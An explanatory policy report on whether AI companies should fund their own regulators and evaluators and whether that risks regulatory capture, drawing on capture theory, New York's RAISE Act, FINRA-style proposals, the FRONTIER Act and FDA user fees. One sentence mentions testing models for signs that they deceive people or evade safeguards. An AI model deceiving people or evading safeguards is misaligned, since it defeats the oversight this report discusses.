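# Paying for AI oversight with AI money, and the risk that the companies capture their regulators

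## How can paying for a regulator give a company influence over it?

AI oversight means checking, from outside a company, how it builds, tests and releases its AI systems. Government bodies do some of this work, and so do evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models or examine a developer's safety practices. All of them need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Governments usually pay for regulation out of general taxes or by charging the firms they regulate. For example, American drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and banks pay many of their supervisors. Several proposals would charge AI companies in a similar way. A long-standing objection is that an agency that depends on an industry's money may come to serve that industry.

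The proposals respond to a very wide gap in money between AI companies and the public bodies that oversee them. The US government tests advanced AI through a small division of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it spends the center's yearly budget in about an hour and a quarter.

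That comparison overstates the problem somewhat, since Anthropic spends much of its money on computing power to train and run models for customers, and an overseer needs far less of it. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year or more. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to make the center permanent in law, expects the figure to be closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The missing money is therefore about what one company spends in half a day, which explains most of the appeal of asking the companies for it.

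Congress has been slow to provide the same sum. The center received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to vote the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the center needed. The center's British counterpart has about eight times its budget according to ABC News, and almost six times according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The two estimates may use different figures for the American budget, since IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. Salaries are also a problem, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July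 2026 that the experts the government needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes its regulator to consistently favor the industry's interests over the public's. The idea comes mostly from the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that his famous article never used the phrase.

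*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and that the state designs and runs it mainly for their benefit. The state can use its power to coerce to give an industry cash, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products, or fix prices. Cash is usually the least attractive, because every newcomer would claim a share. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little to bother finding out. The industry gains enough to organise and pay for what it wants.

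Stigler's best-known test case was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. The limits were lower in states where railway hauls were short, and trucks competed best on short hauls. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so could replace the train between them.

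In Stigler's account, an industry gains influence over its regulator by giving political parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions. The regulator's own budget plays no part, so a regulator funded entirely by taxes can still end up working for the industry. If company fees do harm, they add to the influence the industry can already gain through the parties. Stigler's remedy was to change the political support behind a commission and to reward its members on some basis unrelated to their services to the firms.

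Later writers have found the theory too sweeping. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in ProMarket, an online magazine of economics and politics, lists five core weaknesses in the article and puts overclaiming first. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars after Stigler looked for whoever gained from a regulation and then concluded that the gainers must have bought it. Since almost any rule benefits somebody, that method can hardly fail to find capture. They ask for evidence of three things instead:

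- an account of the public interest in the case at hand, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

The public interest is the hardest item on this list to define. In a later essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one workable standard is what the legislature meant a statute to do.

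Suppose an AI regulator clears a new model for release after a short test, and the model then does harm. The regulator may have judged the evidence honestly and been wrong, had too few testers, lacked the legal power to require a longer test, or been pressured by the company. Only the last is capture, but the decision looks the same from outside in every case. A motive doesn't prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer predicted it. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* says the difficulty is in identifying "influence". Anyone can observe lobbying, but finding influence requires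 estimating what the regulator would have done without the lobbying.

CAISSI is a good case for applying the tests. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models in June 2026, and officials there have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings could be muted in deference to the technology industry. That would be capture if someone showed that the companies had sought the publication ban and that it had left the public worse off. If politicians imposed it for their own reasons, it is a different problem and needs a different remedy. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This is action by a regulated company, but nobody has shown that a bigger testing center would work against the public.

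Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator. Under weak capture, the industry's influence harms the public, but the regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is common. This distinction matters a lot for AI because the realistic alternative to an overseer funded by companies may be one with hardly any money, so a slight bias toward the companies could be worth accepting. They add the term corrosive capture for cases in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. In the older kind of capture, firms used regulation to shut out competitors. Both kinds are possible in AI, since an expensive approval process would also burden smaller rivals.

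They accept that their standard of proof will miss some real cases. A historian can tolerate that, but a legislature drafting a funding law has to act before there is any conduct to examine. It can, however, examine funding dependence, meaning how much an overseer's budget would suffer if the companies it oversees were displeased with it. Most of this dependence is visible in the text of the law.

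### Five ways to fund an overseer

The common ways for industry to fund a regulator differ in who pays, who sets the amount, who can withhold it and what the payer gets in return. People who argue about "industry funding" often fail to separate these questions.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who can withhold it | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation: money that a legislature votes to an agency, usually each year | Taxpayers | The legislature | The legislature | Nothing specific |
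| User fee: a payment for a service, such as the review of an application | The company that wants the service | The legislature or the agency, often after talks with the payers | The company, by not applying; the legislature, by letting the fee lapse | A decision, sometimes by a promised date |
| Assessment: a compulsory charge that divides a regulator's costs among the firms it supervises | Every supervised firm | Usually the agency, under a formula | A firm that can move to another supervisor; otherwise only the legislature | Supervision, and with it the right to operate |
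| Levy: a compulsory charge on an industry for a public purpose | Every firm in the industry, or its customers | The legislature | The legislature, by repeal | Nothing specific |
| Donation | Whoever chooses to | The donor | The donor, at any time | Goodwill, and perhaps a hearing |

Even the first column can mislead, because whoever pays a levy may pass the cost on to others. The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, a chapter of an expert committee's report on the FDA, considered a levy of ten cents on every prescription, which would have raised more than $100 million a year. The committee observed that consumers would ultimately bear the cost, whoever paid the levy. An AI company with many paying customers could likewise pass on at least part of a levy.

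A company's influence also depends on where its money goes. Some American user fees go to the Treasury, and others go straight to the agency that charges them. An agency that doesn't receive the fee has less reason to worry about losing it, but must persuade the legislature to fund it instead. A legislature can also earmark money from any of these instruments, which means limiting it to one named purpose.

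Donations are the easiest kind of funding to start, because they need no new charge, and the easiest to stop. IFP, for example, wants Congress to increase the appropriation for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, and to create a foundation for it, which could accept private gifts. If AI companies donated, each could decide every year whether to keep giving based on whether it liked the results.

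### How the money turns into influence

The simplest way for a company to put pressure on a regulator it pays is to leave for another one. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that choose their markets or their legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator. When a regulator is funded by fees from the firms it supervises, a stricter regulator loses income as well as relevance each time a bank leaves. An AI law could create the same situation by letting a developer choose among several approved evaluators, or among states whose approvals count equally. Companies needn't threaten to leave, because the head of the agency can work out how much income it would lose.

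Even when companies can't leave their regulator, the fee itself may expire. The law behind the FDA's drug fees lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. According to the National Academies, some of the agency's drug reviewers were well aware that some of them would lose their jobs if a displeased industry worked to end the fees and Congress did not replace the money. An expiry date is useful because it makes a legislature reconsider a fee that may have become too high or too low, but it also makes the companies' cooperation valuable when the fee is up for renewal.

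Payers can use that date to ask for promises about performance, usually about speed. The committee had no objection in principle to the FDA's goals, which the agency's managers described as targets that any responsible agency would want. But if the agency kept missing them, the committee reasoned, the drug companies would press for changes at the next round of talks, and managers knew it. Quick decisions are also much easier to count than averted dangers. If an AI regulator promised to finish every pre-release test in thirty days, a tester who found something odd on day twenty-eight would have a reason to ignore it, and no record would show that anything had happened.

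Earmarks, which restrict how a regulator can spend its money, are a less visible form of influence. A company that dislikes part of a regulator's work can agree to generous funding for everything else instead of attacking that part openly. The early drug fee laws paid for the review of new medicines but barred the FDA from spending the money on monitoring harm after approval, and the committee found such restrictions the most troubling part of the arrangement. A similar arrangement for AI might provide generous funding for tests before a model's release but none for investigating accidents or checking models that a company uses only internally. The regulator could then miss problems in those areas even if every test were honest.

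Finally, fees can lead a regulator's staff to think of the companies that pay the fees as customers. Some employees of the FDA's drug center told outside reviewers that industry money made them uncomfortable, and critics spoke of a felt obligation "to please". Other employees supported the fees and noticed no effect on their daily work. This is probably the weakest evidence for any of the fee channels, because it relies on people's accounts of their own motives, and someone whose outlook had shifted might not notice.

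Much of a company's influence over a regulator doesn't depend on fees. The National Academies committee says the drug industry strongly influences politics and regulation whether or not it funds the agency. Companies can give to campaigns and lobby legislators, as in Stigler's theory, or threaten a regulator with lawsuits and political retaliation. They can also offer jobs to regulators. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, became a vice-president at a regulated company. They say only that capture is plausible in this case. The problem of job offers may be worse in AI than in most industries. Kratsios hopes to recruit talented people to the government for "tours of duty", which is a sensible answer to the salary gap. But a tester on a two-year tour presumably expects to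 work in the industry afterwards, and the likely employers are the companies whose models the tester is examining.

A company can also influence a regulator through its expertise. The people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that built it, and a regulator short of experts will tend to adopt their assumptions along with their explanations. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of influence through assumptions and vocabulary cultural capture, and they apply the same three tests to it as to other kinds of capture. Control over access to its models can give a company influence much as paying fees can. Under President Biden, the leading American AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the government's testing center. Companies can stop sharing what they share voluntarily, so even an overseer with a secure budget may depend on their goodwill for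 something to test.

These pressures do the most damage where a regulator has wide discretion. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that AI companies need supervisors who can demand information and use their own judgement, because no other form of regulation would reduce the dangers without stifling useful innovation. Wills accepts that such supervisors sometimes work with little accountability. A supervisor's most important choice is often which questions to pursue, and if a supervisor doesn't pursue one, a later inquiry will find very little evidence to examine.

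### Two regulators with the same budget

In a hypothetical case, regulators A and B each have a budget of $100 million. Each gets $40 million from its legislature and $60 million from five AI companies, which pay $12 million apiece. A post costs $250,000 a year, so one company's payment funds 48 posts. If dependence is measured by the share of funding that comes from industry, both regulators score 60%.

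Regulators A and B operate under different rules. Regulator A charges companies an assessment that has no expiry date. The law fixes the total at $60 million and divides it equally among the companies, and none of them may release a frontier model without A's approval. Regulator B's companies can instead get equally valid approval from an overseer in a neighbouring state. B's fees also lapse this year unless the companies agree to new terms.

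Each regulator now finds that a model has failed a safety test and orders the developer to delay its release for three months, which makes the developer furious. How much money could each regulator lose because of its decision?

For each way of losing money, the cost is the extra risk that strictness brings, multiplied by the sum at stake:

cost of a strict decision = (chance of the loss after a strict decision − chance after a lenient one) × size of the loss

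Regulator A loses no assessment revenue. The developer gets the same $12 million bill next year. If the developer went out of business, the other four would pay $15 million each, and the total would still be $60 million.

For Regulator B, suppose the chance that the developer leaves is 30% after a strict decision and 5% after a lenient one. The strict decision then adds 25 percentage points to the risk of losing $12 million a year, an expected loss of $3 million a year. Suppose also that the companies have a 25% chance of winning a one-third cut in fees at renewal after the strict decision, and a 10% chance otherwise. The cut would be worth $20 million a year, so the extra 15 percentage points add another $3 million to the expected loss. Ignoring the overlap between the two risks, the strict decision costs B about $6 million a year in expectation, or 24 posts. Leniency might also increase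 B's income, since a reputation for it might attract a sixth company paying another $12 million.

Lobbying can also put the appropriation at risk. Suppose the developer's lobbyists add five percentage points to the chance that the legislature cuts its $40 million contribution by a quarter. Each regulator's expected loss from that is $0.5 million. The total expected loss is then $0.5 million for A, all of it tax money, and $6.5 million for B.

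The probabilities are made up, and different ones would change the totals a lot. But the number of companies and the formula for the charge matter whatever the probabilities are. If 500 companies each paid $120,000, losing one would barely affect A's budget, so the small number of frontier developers is part of the danger. If A's law had set the charge as a percentage of each company's revenue, with no fixed total, a delay that cut the developer's revenue by a tenth would cost A $1.2 million. A would then have a small financial stake in the sales of the companies it regulates.

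Regulator B's director may never do this arithmetic explicitly. The director might decide that the failed test was borderline and allow the model's release. The developer then stays and keeps paying fees, though nobody has made a threat. Carpenter and Moss's third test requires intent and action by the industry, and an investigator would find neither in the decision itself. The investigator would need to look several years earlier, at whoever lobbied for the clause that let the companies leave.

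## Who wants AI companies to pay for their own oversight, and what is already law?

New York has passed a law that makes the largest frontier AI developers pay for their regulator. The regulator will be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 and signed a rewritten, final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

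### New York's assessment

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large AI developers to pay for the law's administration. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must file a statement about its owners and contacts and pay a "required share" before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The Department of Financial Services sets the shares by dividing its expenses for running the law, including indirect costs, "pro rata" among the companies. The department already recovers its operating costs through assessments on the banks and insurers it supervises.

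"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act doesn't specify in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and six companies qualify, with combined revenue of $200 billion. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about $1.7 million. If they split it by revenue, a company with $1 billion in revenue would pay $50,000 and one with $100 billion would pay $5 million. The $500 million threshold includes affiliates' revenue. If the department used the same measure to divide the cost, Google's advertising revenue would count toward its bill, and a company that sells only AI would pay far less than Google for a model of the same size.

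The act sets no cap on the total and no expiry date, and the office can write rules to fill in the details. Without a cap, the office can grow as its work grows, but the companies will always have a reason to dispute its spending. A company is unlikely to escape the charge by leaving New York, because the law covers any model that operates even partly in the state. If one did leave, the others would cover its share, as with Regulator A in the example above.

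The penalties for not paying are weaker than the ban on operating suggests. After a hearing, the office can levy an amount equal to the assessments owed, plus $1,000 for each day a company fails to file its statement or correct false information in it. Section 1428 has no separate procedure for shutting down a developer that refuses to pay.

The office this money pays for will mainly receive information from developers. It won't test models or approve their release. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours. Every three months, large developers must also send it a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. From 2028 the office will write an annual report. The state attorney general, who is outside the department, brings any lawsuits and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for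 later ones.

This division of labor limits how much a company could gain by influencing the office, because a friendly office couldn't stop the attorney general from suing. But the attorney general will depend on the office for much of the evidence. The office decides whether to pass on incident reports, add reporting requirements, or let a developer send its risk summaries less often than every three months. If the office came to favor the companies, the bias would probably appear in these decisions. It would be hard to detect, because the act exempts the reports and summaries from the state's public records law.

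Smaller frontier developers must also publish information about their models and report incidents, but only the large ones pay the charge. The large companies will therefore cover the cost of supervising their smaller rivals, which makes it harder for them to use the charge to keep competitors out.

The charge seems to have attracted little attention so far. A client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the act's duties and penalties in detail but doesn't mention the charge.

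### A FINRA for AI

The federal proposals have attracted much more attention. The best known would create a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers at the brokers' expense, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

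Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, suggested a version for AI in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization". Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, made the idea widely known in July. He has since stepped down, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

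In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis calls for a standards body with substantial funding, mostly from industry, because it would have to attract world-class technical staff and run tests that need a lot of computing power. At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and look for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be released in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

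The argument about staff is strong. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. At that price, the federal testing center's entire budget would cover ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. But the argument is partly about pay rules. A private body could pay such salaries out of tax money if Congress gave it enough, while pay rules could prevent a government agency from matching them even if it charged fees.

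Thomas acknowledges that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, including industry assessments and freedom from civil service pay scales, but says it never does. That is slightly overstated, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by assessments and sets its own pay, although its examiners earn far less than $1 million.

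Hassabis doesn't specify whether companies would have to pay, who would set the amount, or whether a company could stop paying. These gaps matter most in the voluntary phase because, if payment were voluntary too, a developer could stop paying and withdraw its next model at the same time. The companies would also help design the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later, mainly so that developers can't train their models to pass them, and it would need a secure budget for that work.

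Google's plan describes the institution in more detail. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, and the organisation would pay market-rate salaries. Outside auditors would check each developer every year. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the organisation. There are good reasons to keep security flaws secret, but if an industry-funded body keeps its audit reports confidential, outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether it has been lenient.

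Thomas gives the most detailed funding proposal. The oversight body would propose its own budget for a government supervisor to approve. The money would come from an assessment on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. To keep the body from being underfunded or growing without limit, the law would set a minimum and a maximum for its funding as percentages of spending on computing. Thomas expects this to reduce any single developer's influence over the budget.

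It probably would, though less than it first appears, because some of the payers would be companies under supervision. Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop advanced models. Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three on the board, which might matter more. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses the same design problem.

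### Who supported it, and who objected

Leaders of rival companies were unusually united in welcoming Hassabis's proposal. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Elon Musk thought it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also lists Senator Dave McCormick among its supporters.

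The companies had a recent reason to want a predictable regulator. In June 2026 the government's use of export controls led Anthropic to disable its two best models temporarily, and OpenAI changed its next model before release at the government's request. Both companies thought the interventions were excessive. Paying for a regulator with known rules and a deadline for its tests could easily cost them less than another unexpected intervention. This fits Stigler's theory that industries try to acquire their own regulation. But most people would also prefer known rules to improvised ones, so the companies' enthusiasm is only weak evidence that the regulator would serve them at the public's expense.

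The White House was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan in July. It would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards, but it was unclear how the regulator would be funded.

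Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft had stalled by late August. Thomas thinks an order alone could not fully implement the plan, because only Congress could make membership compulsory and the rules binding.

Many of the objections concerned conflicts of interest. Kahn quotes Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who considers self-regulation unworkable because most technology companies lack the capacity for it and would face such conflicts. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Critics also pointed to FINRA, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has often accused of favoring the brokerage firms that fund it.

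The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had a different complaint. He accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory, along with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. His objection matters for funding because the body would need compulsory testing to be sure of having something to test, and a compulsory charge rather than voluntary donations to have a secure income.

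Another worry is that the system would protect the largest companies from competition. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, whereas startups and open-source developers would struggle. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary, thinks a self-regulatory organisation could have a narrow role but could never replace public oversight.

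Steele's position allows for an industry-funded body that does technical work, such as developing tests, while a public agency decides what to do about the results. The agency would still need enough money to judge for itself whether the tests were good.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has nearly the opposite concern. It describes how the SEC gradually took control of the self-regulatory organisations beneath it by reviewing their decisions and informally pressing them to change their conduct. If an AI body came under similar control, its supervisor could correct it when it was too lenient, but the body would lose much of its independence from politics. Thomas counts that independence among the body's main advantages because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency is likely to follow the party in power.

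### Other plans for the money

People who want much stricter rules than Hassabis does may also want the industry to pay for oversight. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has called for a licensing agency modeled on the FDA and funded by fees. A regulator funded by fees can still refuse permission, so support for fees is a poor guide to how strict a regulator someone wants.

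OpenAI would rather fund oversight with tax money. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make the federal testing center permanent and appropriate enough money for it, with hiring rules that allow competitive pay. The most capable models would eventually have to undergo the center's tests before release. The center could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and it would have to finish by a deadline set in law. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

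Under this rule, companies could benefit from an underfunded regulator without paying it anything. If Congress cut the center's budget, more tests would run late and more models would be released untested. OpenAI wants the center to take on new duties only as it gets the money and staff for them, which would reduce the problem at the start but wouldn't help if Congress later withdrew the money. Extending the deadline when the budget fell would be safer, although developers would then have to wait longer because of Congress's decisions.

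A framework published in June by Anthropic (2026) focuses on how to pay outside evaluators. Every large developer would have to engage at least one, and the money could come from the government or a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depended on any one developer. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Pooled funding weakens any single company's influence over evaluators, but it does less to counter interests that all the developers share, such as keeping tests short.

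The framework also describes a government agency that could fine developers or stop them from releasing further models, possibly through the courts. Its recommendations on developers' obligations don't specify who would pay for this agency. This gap is surprising because the agency would judge whether the evaluators were qualified and had enough time and access to do their work.

### What the bills in Congress provide

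The main House bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues from both parties. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The office would also keep a register of developers, receive incident reports, and license and oversee private "independent verification organizations". Nolan reports that Trahan wants AI governance to sit in a civilian agency that people can see and question.

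The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers all nine sections of the bill and mentions no fee, levy or appropriation to fund it. Unless Congress added one, in the bill or in a separate law, the new office would presumably have to compete for money in the yearly budget, as the testing center does now. A House discussion draft from June 2026, by contrast, would have given the testing center $100 million a year in public funds, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

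The companies would pay for the private part of the system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large frontier developer to retain an outside auditor every year, and would allow the developer to pay the auditor as long as neither has a financial interest in the other. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a verification organisation, which would continually assess whether they were keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low.

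The bill's sponsors saw that verification organisations could become dependent on the AI companies. To get a license, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. The government's audit office would report to Congress each year on whether the verifiers had stayed independent. But the verifiers would earn their fees from a handful of very large companies, so the rules would have to define independence in a way that allowed for that.

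The funding arrangements in these plans differ as follows. "Not stated" means that the plan leaves the question open.

| Plan | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who can withhold it | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The Department of Financial Services, by dividing its costs | A company, by leaving New York; Congress, by overriding the law | The right to operate in the state |
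| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Not stated | Not stated | A test, and later access to the US market |
| Thomas's self-regulatory organisation | Providers of computing power | The organisation, with its supervisor's approval and within legal limits | Congress, by repeal | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI's expanded testing center | Taxpayers | Congress | Congress | Nothing specific, though developers get a test by a deadline or release without one |
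| FRONTIER Act: the Commerce office | Not stated; taxpayers by default | Congress | Congress | Nothing specific |
| FRONTIER Act: private verifiers | Very large developers | Presumably the developer and the verifier, by contract | Presumably the developer, by changing verifiers | An assessment that the law requires |

The FRONTIER Act could also undo New York's assessment. The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its last section would stop states from imposing their own substantive transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risks. The sponsors' summary names the RAISE Act as one of the laws it targets. New York's office would then have little to administer and therefore little to charge for. Its federal replacement would have wider powers but no guaranteed income.

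Developers therefore have more influence over New York's charge than its text suggests. Although they cannot refuse to pay and carry on as before, they can lobby Congress to override the law. OpenAI already wants a federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures in its own framework. Both companies have reasons unrelated to the charge, which is likely to be tiny compared with their other costs. But a New York office considering a burdensome new reporting requirement would know that the companies funding the office could complain to Congress.

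## What did drug companies get in return for paying the FDA?

New York's charge takes effect in 2027, and the federal AI proposals have not raised any money yet, so the best evidence about such charges comes from older industries. American drug companies have paid the FDA to review new medicines since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992. Their fees now cover most of the cost of those reviews. Every five years, the companies negotiate with the FDA over what it will do in return.

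### The bargain of 1992

Before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and regulators abroad approved 70% of new medicines first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner in 2025, said companies used to deliver their applications by hand because they didn't trust the mail, and could see their own boxes from a year earlier at the back of the warehouse (transcript of the FDA's *Public Meeting on Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization*, 2025).

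The waits were also hard to predict. The *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, explains that the FDA's work grew faster than its appropriations in the 1980s. Because hiring and training depended on yearly budgets, some divisions had far fewer reviewers than they needed, and review times varied widely.

The AIDS epidemic made the delays a political problem because dying patients demanded the chance to take greater risks with new treatments. *Drug Money*, an investigation by the government watchdog group POGO, quotes David Kessler, the commissioner who helped create the fees. He says that money from Congress was "undoubtedly our first, second, and third choice" but wasn't realistic. The drug companies were willing to pay. Their money would add to public funds instead of replacing them, and in return the FDA would hire more reviewers and aim to finish its reviews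 by target dates.

Drug companies got faster approvals in return for their fees. The median time from application to approval for new types of drugs fell from 19.1 months in 1993 to 8.5 months in 2015, according to an FDA analysis that POGO cites. Over the same period, the share of these drugs that the FDA approved at the first attempt rose from 36% to 95%. The 95% figure is probably too high, because the analysis dates from December 2015 and counts only applications that had already received a decision. Better applications could also explain part of the rise.

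The fees were low compared with the benefit. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025. That is less than 0.2% of the average cost of bringing a new medicine to market, which PhRMA, the drug industry's main trade group, puts at $2.6 billion. A few extra months of sales of a successful drug can easily cover the fee.

### How the FDA sets and spends the fees

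Companies pay two kinds of fee. They pay an application fee when they submit a new drug for review, or half that fee if the application needs no clinical data. They also pay a yearly program fee, about $400,000 in 2025, for each eligible prescription product that the FDA has approved.

The agency doesn't start with a price for each review. It calculates how much the fees should raise in total, using a formula in the law, and then divides that total among the expected payers. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* gives these figures for fiscal year 2026:

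| Part of the revenue target | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Base amount, derived from the previous year's target | 1,434.38 |
| Inflation | 72.17 |
| Hiring and keeping specialist staff | 4.00 |
| Growth in the review workload | 0.00 |
| New posts agreed at the 2022 renewal | 4.86 |
| Adjustment to the cash reserve | 0.00 |
| Other costs of the 2022 agreement | 40.63 |
| **Total** | **1,556.04** |

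Program fees must raise 80% of the target and application fees the other 20%. The 2025 target was about $1,479 million, so application fees had to raise about $296 million, the equivalent of 69 full fees at $4.3 million each.

The law fixes the total raised from fees, so each payer owes more when there are fewer payers. Andrew Kish, an FDA official, said at the 2025 meeting that companies had paid the fee on fewer than half of applications in four of the previous five years, after adjusting for applications that owe only half a fee. Many of the others qualified for exemptions, such as those for small businesses and rare-disease drugs. Without exemptions, the fee would have been about half as large.

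This formula protects the FDA from pressure over individual drugs. A company pays its application fee before the review, so the agency keeps the money even if it rejects the drug. If the FDA approves the drug, the company starts paying a program fee, but adding a payer mostly lowers everyone's fee in later years instead of increasing the agency's budget. Annetta Beauregard of BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group, told the meeting that fees are never tied to the outcome of a review, and the rules support her claim. In this respect the FDA is like Regulator A in the earlier example, which lost no fee income when it delayed a model.

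The law is also meant to keep Congress funding drug review. The FDA can spend the fees in any year only if it spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review. The minimum is what the FDA spent in 1997, about $148 million, adjusted for consumer price inflation. For 2026 it was about $295 million.

This floor has stopped Congress from withdrawing its money, but the public share has still shrunk. Fee revenue rose more than twelvefold, from $118 million in 1998 to $1,458 million in 2025, while the floor roughly doubled. According to Kish, fees paid for 7% of the drug review program when they began and now pay for 78%. An AI law with a similar floor could have the same result, since a growing industry would soon need far more oversight than a floor that rises with inflation could fund. The law would work better if it required public money to cover a minimum share of the total cost.

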